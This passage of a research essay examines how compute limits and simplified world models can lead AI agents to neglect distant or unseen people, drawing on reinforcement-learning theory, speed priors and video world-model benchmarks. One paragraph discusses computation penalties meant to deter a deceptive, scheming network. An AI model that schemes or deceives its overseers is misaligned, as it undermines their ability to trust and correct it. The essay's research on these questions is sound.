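$\mathcal{R}(D)$ is the number of bits the simplified model needs. $\bar{\Gamma}$ is a cap on how much reward the agent gives up for the information it gains, and the proof assumes that such a cap exists. The second term accounts for the reward lost by simplifying the model. With 10 steps per episode, rewards between 0 and 1, and $D = 0.0001$, it comes to 0.2 per episode, out of a possible 10. A designer can instead fix the number of bits rather than the tolerance, and the agent then aims for the least distorted model that fits within that number.

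If neither the reward nor any value used in training depends on the residents, errors about them cause no distortion, so the model allocates no bits to them even when the tolerance is zero. If the reward includes them, their share of the bits depends on how much they affect value, and distance alone doesn't reduce it.

Delayed losses count for less, however, and anything that happens after the last step of an episode counts for nothing. Within an episode, at the earlier discount of 0.99 per day, a loss of 8 to the residents a year from now lowers today's value by about 0.2, or 2.5% of the loss. If the developers tolerate errors in value larger than 0.2, the model can leave out the river, and the agent then counts none of the loss. The designers chose the discount factor, but the simplification causes the rest of the neglect, so here a compute limit does make the agent discount distant people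 further.

A model built for reward can also leave out whatever contributes little to it. Arumugam and Van Roy imagine an agent whose every action affects $N$ separate environments at once, where the $n$th can contribute at most $1/n$ to the reward. They expect their algorithm to learn the first few and ignore the rest. But with 100 environments, the first ten can contribute up to 2.93 in total, and the other ninety up to 2.26. If each environment were a village downstream, ignoring the last ninety would leave nearly half of the possible reward out of the model. The tolerance $D$ offers some protection because it applies to the total error, so a strict enough $D$ would not let the agent drop all ninety. A developer who considered each village separately, and removed it because its own effect was below some threshold, would lose that protection.

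So far this is mainly theory. A shorter paper by the same authors, *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), points to a standard algorithm for step 2 that is practical when the set of simplified models is discrete. Both papers leave open how to run the method in large, high-dimensional environments.

### Modeling what others do to the agent

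Another way to save computation is to model one part of the world in detail and replace everything else with a forecast of how it will affect that part. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling call this influence-based abstraction in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019). In their example, a waiter needs to know how long a dish will take, but not how the cook prepares it.

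The method starts with a world that contains several agents and many variables. For the agent that is planning, it keeps a set of local variables, which must include everything that directly affects the agent's observations or its reward. "Local" has nothing to do with physical distance. The method then replaces the outside world with a probability distribution,

$$I(u_t \mid D_t),$$

where $u_t$ stands for the outside variables and actions that act directly on the local ones, and $D_t$ is the part of the local history that helps to predict them.

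In one of their examples, a rover crosses a planet while a satellite sometimes sends it a route. The satellite must manage its battery and may also help other rovers. The rover can ignore all of that because it only needs the probability that a route will arrive, which it can predict from when past routes arrived. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that an agent planning with the exact distribution $I$ finds a policy as good as the one it would find by modeling the whole world.

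Suppose the town's waterworks sometimes cuts off the supply to the factory's tanks. The agent needs the probability of a cut tomorrow. In its model, it can replace the waterworks' pumps, staff and customers with that one number.

A model can predict the town's effects on the factory perfectly and still leave out all of the factory's effects on the town. Oliehoek and colleagues note in a footnote that an agent also influences others, "but this is irrelevant for best response computation". Suppose the residents' health depends on which cycle the agent runs, but doesn't affect the agent's observations or reward, even indirectly. Deleting their health from the model changes no prediction that the agent uses, so its plan stays the same.

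The guarantees for approximate versions have the same gap. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, train a neural network to predict the influence and prove that

$$\text{loss in value} \le 2h^2 |R| \max \lVert I - \hat{I} \rVert_1,$$

where $h$ is the number of steps, $|R|$ is the size of the largest reward, and the last term is the worst error in the predicted probabilities. This is a loose limit. Over ten steps, with rewards of at most 1, an error of half a percentage point in the chance of a water cut allows a loss of up to 2, out of a possible 10. Congeduti and colleagues found that better predictions did go with better policies in simulations of the rover, a road network and a firefighting team. But the loss on the left is the planning agent's own loss. The limit could be zero for a model that has no forecast of the residents'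 health.

Outgoing effects do matter if they come back to affect the agent. In the road network, the agent controls the traffic lights at one of four junctions and tries to keep cars from queuing there. Cars that leave may re-enter the network by another road and change the flow into the junction later. The agent then has a reason to remember the cars it sent away, because doing so helps it predict new arrivals.

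A factory agent would have a similar reason to track its solvent if sick residents complained and an inspector then shut the plant. But its model would only need the link between solvent and inspections, and could leave out the illness in between. The agent would also only have this reason for residents whose complaints reach the inspector, so its model would still leave out people who are too poor, too young or too far downstream to complain.

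Putting the residents' health into the reward makes it a local variable under the definition, even if they live 200 kilometers away. The agent can still leave out the river and predict their health from its own record of past rinses. But Congeduti and colleagues note that the relevant history usually grows with time and that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with its length. If the solvent takes months to arrive, the exact calculation soon becomes impossible and the agent has to approximate. Distant people are then harder to model than nearby ones, even though the reward counts both.

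### What survives at a distance

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that only a small amount of summary information about anything survives at a distance. In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), he considers a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before, like the players in a game of telephone. The information that the $n$th variable carries about the first can never increase as $n$ grows. He argues that, in the limit of a long chain, the only information left is in quantities that each link passes on perfectly.

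For example, suppose each link passes on a yes-or-no fact but gets it wrong 10% of the time. After ten links, the answer is right about 55% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. If every link copies the fact exactly, it is still right after a thousand links. Similarly, in a sealed box of gas, the positions of individual molecules soon stop mattering, but the total energy stays the same.

A small model may be enough to predict the effects of a long causal chain. If the solvent doesn't break down, the total amount released is conserved, while the exact minute of the flush and the swirls in the drain soon make no difference. An agent could therefore predict the dose that reaches the town from one or two numbers, without simulating every meter of river.

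Besides the total dose, a person's welfare depends on whether they drink from a well or a filtered tap, how much they drink, and whether they are pregnant or already ill. These facts are local to the town, and little information about them reaches the factory. The information that does is probably an aggregate, such as the town's total demand for water. Such a summary may include the residents as a group, but usually not any particular resident. An agent that relies on summaries could therefore estimate well how much solvent reaches the town and still represent everyone there as the same average person.

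The theorem is about what information reaches a distant place, so it doesn't establish what matters there. It also describes long chains in the limit, and a real river may have few enough links for some detail to survive. The relevant distance is measured in noisy steps rather than kilometers, so an instrument and an internet connection can make a faraway person close. If a resident emails a water test to the factory, computers copy the figures exactly, and the factory receives a precise fact about one household.

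### Models trained on broad data

One objection is that developers increasingly build agents on general-purpose models. These models learn to predict large amounts of varied data before anyone chooses a particular reward, so their training doesn't limit them to information relevant to one factory's reward.

Grimm and colleagues prove that as the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models remain value equivalent, until only the true one is left. Walsh and colleagues propose a practical version, which is to solve many tasks and keep every variable that any of them needed. They note that these variables may not be enough if the sample of tasks is small or the new task is rare.

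The kind of variety in a model's tasks matters more than the amount. Suppose a slightly bigger factory has two possible conditions for the tanks and two for the water, making four states, and there are two possible actions. For each of the eight combinations of state and action, a model has to give the probabilities of the four possible next states. Three of these are free to vary, because the four must add up to 1, so the whole model has 24 free numbers. If the model gets the values right for tasks that concern only the tanks, that fixes one number per combination, the probability that the tanks will be clean. The other 16, which describe the water, can still take many different values. A thousand more tasks about the tanks would not constrain those 16 any further, because only tasks that depend on the water can do that.

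The theorem in *General agents contain world models* likewise guarantees an accurate model only of things that matter to the agent's goals.

Models trained to predict can also merge states, even though prediction is a broader task than earning one reward. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on move sequences from the board game Othello, then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they tended to allow the same legal next moves as the real ones. The networks seemed to group positions that led to the same predictions, much as the factory model grouped two states that led to the same reward. Another network, trained on the orbits of planets, predicted their paths well but did not apply Newton's law of gravity when the researchers adapted it to predict forces.

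These were small networks trained on narrow data, so they are weak evidence about a large language model. Such a general-purpose model could infer from ordinary text that rinse water might harm a town downstream, so it would probably have a variable for "people downstream" and be able to use it if the reward changed. But it is likely to lack information about this town's residents unless someone provides it, because particular residents may well fall below the frequency cutoff that Li found.

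## Whether a penalty on computation favours worlds without unseen people

A limit on running time could in principle lead an agent to doubt that unseen people exist, which is worse than representing them in less detail. Suppose an agent prefers explanations of its data that take little computation. A world with a town downstream of a factory takes more computation to simulate than a world that ends at the factory's drain, so the agent might conclude that the town probably doesn't exist. Whether it would depends on how it measures simplicity.

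### Charging for code

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, is an idealised method of prediction that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write the prior (initial) probability of data $x$ as

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \to x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where the sum covers every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit of code halves a program's contribution. As data arrive, the agent discards the programs that predicted something else. No algorithm can compute $M$ exactly, so researchers use it as a theoretical standard.

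The formula does not penalise memory or running time. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Belief in the Implied Invisible* that it should not. If the laws of physics take 100 bits to write down, their prior probability is about $2^{-100}$, whether they govern one galaxy or a billion. The program contains the laws only once, so extra galaxies increase its memory use but not its length.

Yudkowsky's main example is a photon sent into empty space. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon eventually gets too far away to ever affect the sender again. Its continued existence follows from equations that explain what people do observe, so believing that it vanishes at that point would require an extra law of physics. He calls the belief that it still exists a belief in the "implied invisible". Believing without evidence that the photon hit a speck of dust would be a belief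 in an "additional invisible", which needs its own support. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) makes a similar point about apples on planets in other galaxies. Nobody can check that they fall, but a theory with separate laws for them would be more complicated.

Yudkowsky ends with a case in which people leave for a distant supercluster of galaxies in a ship travelling at nearly the speed of light. By the time they have founded a colony, the expansion of the universe will prevent any message from getting back. The laws that predict the ship's departure also predict its arrival, so the people deciding whether to launch it should count the colonists' lives. There would be no altruistic reason to launch it if it ceased to exist once it was out of reach.

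Under this rule, being unobserved doesn't make people less probable if their existence follows from what the agent already believes. In the factory, the chemistry that explains the tanks also implies that the solvent stays harmful after it leaves the drain. But the agent needs separate evidence, such as a map or knowledge of other rivers, to infer that a town draws water from the river.

Commenters on the essay objected that laws alone don't predict much. To simulate a particular person, a program also needs the starting positions of the particles, which take bits to write down. Yudkowsky had allowed that extra particles do count against a model if its predictions depend on exact positions. One commenter distinguished between data that the programmer has to supply, which should count, and memory that the program fills as it runs, which needn't. So a program that lists every resident's medical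 history is long, but one that simulates how towns develop may be short. Another commenter doubted that memory should go completely uncounted, but thought that a small penalty for it would rarely change a judgement.

A program that predicts one agent's data also has to specify where in the world that agent is. Picking out one household among 10 million takes about 23 bits. According to a reply in the same discussion, the program needs only enough of this address to predict the next observation. This requirement also doesn't favour a program that skips unseen households, because that program must still specify which household to keep.

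Some addresses are shorter than others; in binary, household number 1 has a one-digit address and household number 9,999,999 has a 24-digit one. One could care more about people who are easier to describe, instead of using description length only to judge what is probable. The objection is that both households are equally real and illness is equally bad in each, so this would be as arbitrary as caring more about people with short surnames. It would also give people with longer addresses a lower moral weight rather than an as-if discount.

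### Charging for running time

The speed prior gives a lower initial probability to hypotheses that take longer to compute. Schmidhuber, who introduced it in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), postulates that the total probability of all data that take more than $t$ steps to compute, even by the most efficient method, should be inversely proportional to $t$. He imagines a "Great Programmer" who generates universes on a computer with limited resources and is less likely to run those that need more computation. In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, he compares this to an everyday computer, which produces most of its files within microseconds and takes days to produce very few.

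Filan and colleagues define a variant that is easier to work with:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the time program $p$ takes to produce $x$. Doubling the running time now halves a program's contribution, just as an extra bit of code does. The total charge, in bits, is

$$|p| + \log_2 t(p,x).$$

Suppose an agent observes one household in a region of $N$ households, each of which takes the same time to simulate. One program simulates them all. Another adds a 20-bit rule that skips every household the agent can't see. Both programs predict the agent's data equally well. The full program takes $N$ times as long to run, which adds $\log_2 N$ bits to its penalty, while the extra code adds 20 bits to the skipping program's penalty.

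| Households | Extra charge for simulating all | Extra charge for skipping | Probability of the full world | Expected number of households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 20 bits | 99.9% | 999 |
| 1 million | 19.9 bits | 20 bits | 51% | 512,000 |
| 10 million | 23.3 bits | 20 bits | 9.5% | 949,000 |
| 1 billion | 29.9 bits | 20 bits | 0.1% | 1.05 million |

The probabilities assume that these two programs are the only candidates. The full world is much more probable than the alternative with 1,000 households and less probable with 10 million. The two are equally probable at $2^{20}$ households, or about 1.05 million.

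The expected number of households never rises above that figure, however many the full world contains. An agent that maximised expected welfare would therefore act as though each household mattered about a tenth as much if there were 10 million, and a thousandth as much if there were a billion. This as-if discount is unusually hard to correct, because both programs predict the same observations and the agent cannot learn from them which program is right.

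The same arithmetic applies to people who are distant in time. Schmidhuber infers that the universe has at most a $2^{-n}$ chance of lasting $2^n$ times longer than it has so far, unless its early history was unusually hard to compute. The chance that it lasts about 1,000 times longer would be at most one in 1,000, so an agent that accepted this prior would expect few people to live that late.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, considered a penalty on computation because it would limit the influence of enormous numbers. In his example, a stranger threatens to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people unless paid five dollars. The number has a short description, so if only program length is penalised, the number of victims can grow much faster than the threat's probability shrinks. Penalising time and memory would solve this, but Yudkowsky calls it a hack and asks whether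 explanations that need more computation are less likely to be true. If they are, he adds, perhaps he should also think the galaxies are "tiny lights on a painted backdrop". In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he instead favours combining a complexity penalty with a "leverage penalty", which makes it less probable that one person's choice affects a vast number of others. This allows any number of unseen people to exist, but the agent still doubts that it can help very many of them at once.

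The household example makes skipping look easier than it probably is. Twenty bits is about two and a half characters of ordinary text. If the rule took ten characters, or 80 bits, the break-even point would be about $10^{24}$ households, far more than there are on Earth. (The exact length depends on the programming language, and a built-in command for skipping things would make the rule shorter.) Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's original formula effectively counts a program's length twice. The 20-bit rule would then count as 40 bits, and the formula would favour skipping only above about a trillion households.

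The result also depends on how much computation the observed part of the world needs. If the agent observes a factory that takes as long to simulate as 1,000 households, adding 10 million households makes the program run about 10,000 times as long. That adds only 13 bits to its penalty, so the full world gets more weight.

Skipping people is also harder if they leave traces. Residents use water, write letters and appear in censuses. A program that skips them has to either imitate these traces, which takes extra code, or work out the residents' lives when a letter arrives, which takes computing time. Skipping saves the most computation for people who never leave a trace that reaches the agent, such as the colonists on Yudkowsky's ship.

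The speed prior has a stronger effect on fine physical detail. Simulating a quantum system on an ordinary computer can take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles, so the penalty grows in proportion to that number and can reach thousands of bits. A short rule that replaced unseen atoms with an approximation could easily reduce the penalty by more bits than the rule takes to state. But a rough simulation of a town can still contain its residents, so this argument supports a coarse model of the town more than a model with an empty riverbank.

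### Believing in people without simulating them

The main reply is that an agent can believe someone exists without computing what they do all day. Programmers call this lazy evaluation. The program stores instructions for calculating a value and carries them out only when it has to use the value.

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes an agent that works this way. Its world model is a network of causes and effects, much of which exists only as instructions for filling in more detail. The agent can value the happiness of people it has never thought about, because it only has to calculate how its utility (the score it gives to a state of the world) changes with the things its actions influence, not its total utility.

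Suppose utility is the sum of the welfare $u_i$ of 10 million households, and only 1,000 of them drink from the factory's river. The difference between the two cleaning cycles is

$$U(\text{fast}) - U(\text{slow}) = \sum_{i \in A} \left[ u_i(\text{fast}) - u_i(\text{slow}) \right],$$

where $A$ is the set of households that the choice affects. The other 9,999,000 have the same welfare under both cycles, so their terms cancel. The agent makes the right choice without calculating anything about them, and each would count in full if a later decision affected them. The cancellation does depend on adding up welfare. An agent that cared about the gap between the best-off and worst-off households would need to know something about those it didn't affect.

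Lazy evaluation also weakens the case for an empty world under the speed prior. A lazy program that describes all 10 million households can produce the agent's data about as fast as one that leaves out the unseen ones, because neither program runs them. Both need some code to decide what to run. When a decision depends on an unseen household, only the lazy program can fill in the details.

This reply assumes that the running time is the agent's own. If the universe is a running program, as Schmidhuber supposes, people whom the program never computes may not exist. But an agent's shortage of computing power is no evidence for that view, just as a slow computer gives a weather forecaster no reason to expect simpler weather. The speed prior therefore needs a separate argument about how the world came about.

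A lazy agent can still neglect people. It has to know that the residents belong in $A$ before it calculates anything about them, so it needs at least a rough causal map from the tanks to the drain, the river and the wells. If the map stops at the drain, the agent chooses the same cycle as an agent that thinks nobody lives there, until someone adds the missing link. If a decision affects 10 million households, laziness doesn't help, and the agent has to use samples or averages.

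### Penalties in neural networks

No practical system computes the speed prior directly. Filan and colleagues prove that neither their version nor Schmidhuber's can be computed in polynomial time in general.

Most neural networks also perform a fixed number of operations per step, so ignoring the residents doesn't make such a network faster. Modelling them does use capacity that could go to other things. Ordinary training seems to favour simple functions, as Colognese (2022) notes in *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*. This is closer to a penalty on program length than to a penalty on running time. A network that has learned from many examples that solvent harms people might therefore apply the same rule to people it has no data on, since an exception for them would make the function more complicated.

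However, developers can penalise computation. Colognese describes three ways to do it: use the smallest network that performs well, let a network run repeatedly on its own output and penalise the number of runs, or add exits partway through the network so that it can answer early. The penalty is meant to discourage deception, because a deceptive program spends computation on scheming that doesn't improve its performance. But if the performance measure ignored the residents, the penalty would also discourage computation about them, and could remove consideration for third parties along with the scheming.

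How computation is measured would affect which people the penalty leads a model to discount. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists the average number of activations per task and the network's depth as possible measures. A network can process many separate households in parallel, so a penalty on depth needn't rise with their number. It would rise with the number of sequential steps, which could make the penalty higher for considering people at the end of a long causal chain. A penalty on total activations would rise with both the number of households and the number of steps.

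Practical penalties also often grow in proportion to computation, while the speed prior's penalty grows only with its logarithm. Simulating 10 million households instead of 1,000 adds 13 bits to the speed prior's penalty but multiplies a proportional penalty by 10,000. This difference matters only if the network simulates households one by one. A trained network would more likely use an average, which takes about as much computation for a village as for a city.

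Language models that reason in writing come closest to having a variable running time. If a penalty on length made such a model stop before its reasoning reached the river, asking directly who lives downstream could be enough to elicit what it had learned about such towns. A very strong penalty during training might do more lasting damage. Colognese warns that the fastest program for a set of training tasks may resemble a lookup table, which stores answers without any general rule. A table of cleaning schedules would contain no information about the town, so a direct question could not elicit any.

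## What video world models do with things that leave the frame

Video models offer a direct way to test how a learned world model handles something that has left the frame. They generate a video of what happens next from a starting image and a text description. Some also follow camera commands, so a user can turn away from a scene and look back. A tester can start a process, hide it for a few seconds and check whether it has advanced.

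### Watched and hidden processes

Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, built a benchmark of 225 such tasks, called STEVO-Bench. The tasks fall into six categories:

- continuous processes, such as a burning fuse
- simple motion, such as a falling tennis ball
- changes in how objects relate to each other, such as rain filling a bowl
- transformations, such as a wine glass falling off a table
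- cause and effect, such as a hand flicking a light switch
- the expected behavior of people and animals, such as sprinters in a race

Each task has a starting image, an instruction that starts the process and an instruction that hides it. For ordinary video models, a piece of cardboard or a curtain blocks the view, or the lights go off. Models with camera control have to turn the camera until the object is out of frame, then turn it back.

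Each video then goes through five automatic checks, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that can interpret video, answers one narrow question at a time. The first two test whether the process started and whether the object was properly hidden while it was under way. Videos that fail either check are left out of the results. CogVideoX hid the object in 22% of its videos and GEN3C in 91%. The other three checks cover whether the process advanced while hidden, whether anything physically impossible happened, and whether the scene otherwise stayed the same. On a sample of 180 videos, the progress check agreed with human annotators 79.5% of the time, slightly more often than the annotators agreed with each other.

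| Model | Process advanced | Physically plausible | Scene coherent | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 17.4% | 82.6% | 66.5% | 8.7% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 13.1% | 85.5% | 69.7% | 8.1% |
| WAN 2.2 | 7.7% | 52.0% | 58.4% | 0.9% |
| HY-Video 1.5 | 4.1% | 42.1% | 59.1% | 0.9% |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 1.4% | 68.5% | 67.1% | 0.5% |
| Genie 3 (camera control) | 2.9% | 15.2% | 27.3% | 0% |
| HY-WorldPlay (camera control) | 0% | 72.2% | 88.2% | 0% |
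| Lingbot (camera control) | 3.4% | 40.7% | 76.3% | 0% |
| GEN3C (camera control) | 0% | 30.6% | 82.4% | 0% |

The physics check detects impossible events but not missing ones, so a video in which nothing moves can still pass. HY-WorldPlay therefore scores well on physics and coherence despite showing no progress.

The models often got the same processes right when nothing blocked the view. Ma and colleagues report that, for Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro together, the process advanced in 84.6% of cases when visible and 17.4% when hidden. The second figure may be slightly off, since it equals Veo 3's score alone in the main results, where the two models average about 15%, but the gap is large either way. In one example, an air mattress with an open valve deflated normally with the lights on but stopped deflating when they went off.

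The published results are broken down by model, not category, so they don't show whether people freeze more or less often than butter on a stove.

Models with camera control mostly treated the scene as static. When they did keep a process going, they tended not to follow the camera command. In one video of a rocket launch, the command was to keep turning right, but the camera tilted up to follow the rocket.

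Ma and colleagues conclude that giving a model memory of earlier views strengthens its bias toward static scenes rather than correcting it. They tried VMem, which stores these views and retrieves them when the camera returns. It reproduced the first frame almost perfectly, which is wrong if something should have changed in the meantime. Their conclusion is plausible, but they did not measure the effect. They looked at the output of only this model, and its videos had too many visual artifacts to score.

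### Objects that return in the wrong state

An object that leaves the frame can fail to reappear, or reappear in the wrong state. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures these two failures separately. Its benchmark, WRBench, covers 9,600 videos from 23 models. In one task a cat jumps onto a bed while the camera is turned away, so it should be on the bed when the camera turns back.

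Only 2,073 of the videos showed an object leaving and returning clearly enough to judge. Kling, a commercial model that takes only text instructions, did so in 3.3% of its videos because it usually kept the object on screen. Gen3C, which builds a 3D record of the scene from an existing video, did so in 73%. But models that brought objects back more often did not bring them back in a better state. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gen3C scored 0.640 for the state of returned objects, while a Wan model that brought them back in only 12% of videos scored 0.664.

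The type of change also mattered. Events in which the object moved somewhere else raised the score by 0.038 on average, while events that changed the object in place, such as folding or tipping over, lowered it by 0.068. Lu and colleagues suggest that a new position gives the model something to track against the background, while a change in place doesn't. If this carries over to other world models, they may be worse at predicting what happens to the residents downstream of the factory, who get ill without moving.

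*MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 360 real and computer-rendered clips in which something changes, disappears and reappears. Its main score measures how reliably an image-recognition system can find the object again after it should have returned. The best of the ten models, HunyuanWorldPlay, scored 0.582. Even this may overstate its ability, because the object only has to be recognizable, so a frozen one can score well. LTX-Video scored 0.330 largely because it barely moved the camera, so the object never left the frame.

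*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these benchmarks, tests both kinds of memory. It gave nine models 200 cases in which things should stay the same and 60 in which they should change out of view. HY-WorldPlay scored highest on all seven measures of keeping things the same but started only 31.7% of the events it was supposed to show.

### LiveWorld and its cap on monitors

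Duan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LiveWorld*, designed a system specifically to keep events going out of sight. They consider a complete moving 3D model of everything unseen too expensive to maintain, so they assume that most of the world stays still and spend computation only on the few things that move. The system generates video in rounds of 65 frames, about four seconds each:

1. It adds the walls, ground and other fixed surroundings it has just seen to a 3D map. It cuts people, animals and vehicles out of this map.
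2. A detector looks through the latest frames for anything that can move by itself. If it finds something new in a place that isn't already covered, the system puts a "monitor" there. A monitor works like a fixed virtual security camera.
3. Each monitor generates its own short video of what happens next at its location, whether or not the main camera is looking. A language model writes the script, for example that a person walks to a bench and leans on it.
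4. The system turns the moving figures in those videos into 3D shapes that change over time.
5. It projects the fixed map and the updated figures onto the main camera's view, and a video model fills in the picture.

Duan and colleagues cap the number of monitors "to maintain computational efficiency"; in their experiments the cap is three. When a new monitor would exceed the cap, the system discards the one farthest from the observer.

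Here, a compute limit explicitly removes distant entities from a world model. Suppose the main camera moves around the factory, and an operator, a dock worker, a night guard and a resident on the riverbank are in four separate places. By the time the camera reaches the riverbank, it has seen all four, and the system removes the operator, who is back at the tanks and now the farthest away. When the camera returns to the tanks, the detector finds the operator again and the system removes the resident. If the camera spends most of its time indoors, the model will usually leave out the resident. Because the fixed map doesn't include people, someone who loses their monitor may vanish from the model altogether, rather than just being estimated coarsely.

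The rule considers only physical distance from the camera, not how much could happen to each person or whether anything the agent does affects them. With the same amount of computing, the system could instead drop whoever is least likely to matter to the next decision, or update all four people less often. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the model's accuracy depends on how a designer balances the number of monitors against computing time. Their experiments remove whole components of the system but don't vary the cap, so how much it reduces accuracy is unknown.

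LiveWorld was tested on its own benchmark, LiveBench, which has 100 scenes and 400 camera paths that leave a scene and return to it. A vision model checked whether the scripted events had happened.

| System | Script followed, first return | Script followed, second return |
|---|---|---|
| LiveWorld | 59.1% | 54.6% |
| LiveWorld without monitors' simulation | 18.5% | 14.0% |
| Hunyuan-GameCraft | 20.1% | 10.3% |
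| Spatia | 19.2% | 14.7% |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 7.7% | 5.0% |

These figures are for returns to the original viewpoint. Turning off the simulation barely affected the background, so the gain came from the computation used for things out of view. When two events happened at once, human judges found that both succeeded in 26% of LiveWorld's videos with the simulation and in none without it.

LiveWorld looks worse on WRBench. It brought objects back in 39.6% of videos, but their state scored 0.600, lower than for any of the four plain Wan models. The difference may come from the scripts. On LiveBench, each monitor gets a sentence describing where the person goes, whereas WRBench's prompts don't reveal the outcome. Following a script is easier than working out the consequences of an event, and an agent that wants to know what its rinse water will do has to work out the consequences.

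LiveWorld also instructs its detector to treat water as unable to move on its own, so a river would never get a monitor. Events at one monitor can't affect events at another, a limitation Duan and colleagues leave to future work. A model built this way could show people walking along the riverbank but couldn't show the factory's solvent reaching them.

### World Observer's low-resolution surroundings

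*World Observer* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of earlier models into four types. An object can stick to the frame when the camera turns, disappear for good, freeze, or come back as an "impostor" in a plausible but wrong state. Freezing makes a model underestimate change, while an impostor could reflect either too little change or too much.

Their system generates two videos at once. One shows what the agent sees, and the other, called the observer, is a 360-degree panorama that continues wherever the agent looks. The two exchange information at every time step. A full-quality panorama would take a lot of compute, so the system generates it at 640 by 320 pixels. The panorama covers the whole surroundings with less than a quarter of the pixels in the agent's 1280 by 704 view. When something comes back into view, the system uses high-resolution stills taken from the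 first frame to restore sharpness.

World Observer therefore responds to its compute limit by blurring everything that is out of view, whereas LiveWorld drops whatever is farthest away. Blurring seems much safer for the people out of view, since everyone in the panorama keeps some representation, but it loses small changes first. A panorama this coarse can show that someone has crossed the street, but probably not that they have turned pale. The sharp stills used to fill in the detail were taken before that change.

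Choi and colleagues tested the system on clips of 77 frames, short enough for a model to process whole, so running out of memory could not explain a failure. In simulated street scenes, they compared the full system with a version that received the same inputs but did not generate the panorama. Generating it raised agreement between the objects' hidden motion and their true motion from 0.387 to 0.531. The full system has 2 billion parameters and did better on hidden motion overall than models with up to 28 billion, though it starts with a panorama of the scene that most of the other models were not given.

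A designer can place observers away from the agent, including in places it can't see. With two observers, objects left and re-entered the view correctly in 72% of cases, up from 58% with one. To cover the riverbank, the designer would have to think of putting an observer there.

### An obstacle that fades from a plan

Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, studied a simulated car that, unlike the systems above, makes decisions. It plans by imagining the next 12 to 15 steps with its world model and choosing the best-scoring actions. They trained a small classifier to detect from the model's internal state whether there was an obstacle ahead, then applied the same classifier to the states the model imagined.

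Accuracy here is the chance that the classifier scores a random scene with an obstacle higher than a random scene without one, so 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.85 when the model could see the road, then fell to 0.79 after one imagined step, 0.77 after five, 0.74 after ten and 0.71 after fifteen. The obstacle was in view at the start, and the model gradually lost track of it as it predicted further ahead.

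The planner also ran five versions of the prediction component side by side, so that disagreement between them could flag unreliable predictions. The disagreement was no better than guessing at distinguishing scenes with obstacles from scenes without (0.52). All five versions dropped the obstacle from their predictions in the same way, so disagreement gave the planner no warning.

The car avoided all 28 obstacles when the simulator supplied their coordinates and none when it didn't. This comparison exaggerates the effect of forgetting, because Kwon and colleagues also removed several other aids, including the penalty for staying in a blocked lane. But the car still avoided none after they trained the model to recognize obstacles and gave the planner a preference against states that contained them.

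This is the closest evidence here to a plan that neglects something because it is several causal steps away, but it comes from one trained model and stationary obstacles. Some of the decline in accuracy may also be an artifact, because the classifier was trained on observed states and imagined states may differ from them. Kwon and colleagues reply that a fixed mismatch would cause one drop at the first step, whereas accuracy kept falling. They agree that retraining the classifier on imagined states would be the clean test.

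### How much a compute limit explains

The STEVO-Bench results are hard to attribute to a shortage of computation. A video model generally does the same amount of computation whatever the clip shows, so Veo 3 had as much computing power available when the mattress was in the dark as when it was in the light. Pausing a hidden process isn't a mistake in itself. A model that used lazy evaluation could stop simulating the mattress while the lights were off and catch up when they came back on, but these models mostly don't catch up.

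Only WRBench comes close to testing whether a bigger model would do better, because it includes two pairs of Wan models that differ mainly in size.

| Model | Parameters | Object returned clearly | State of returned objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 1.3 billion | 13.8% | 0.657 |
| Wan 2.1 | 14 billion | 18.2% | 0.621 |
| Wan 2.2 | 5 billion | 12.0% | 0.664 |
| Wan 2.2 | 14 billion active | 17.6% | 0.649 |

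In both pairs, the larger model brought more objects back but showed their state slightly less accurately. These results don't establish that size does harm, because the differences are small, each score rests on fewer than 100 videos, and the larger models may have brought back harder cases that the smaller ones never returned to view. But the scores also show no strong benefit from size, which should have been visible.

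Giving a model more of its own history doesn't reliably help either. Zhou and colleagues kept one model fixed and changed which earlier frames it could use. The model did better on most memory measures, and took less time, with recent frames plus those relevant to the current view than with the full history.

Training data explains the freezing more convincingly. According to Ma and colleagues, developers teach camera control largely with rendered videos in which the camera moves through a motionless scene. A model trained on these would learn that nothing in the scene moves while the camera turns. Lu and colleagues add that no published training objective rewards a model for correctly predicting what happens out of view. As with the factory's residents, more memory would not fix that.

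Compute limits start to matter when designers try to fix this neglect. LiveWorld and World Observer both simulate what is out of view, and both need more compute the more they simulate. Their designers had to decide what to drop or blur, and in both systems those decisions put things out of view at a disadvantage. As developers adopt such methods, the main cause of neglect could shift from training data to compute budgets. Researchers could test this by training models of several sizes on the same videos, or by varying LiveWorld's cap from one monitor to ten, and scoring the hidden events each time. None of these papers reports such a test.

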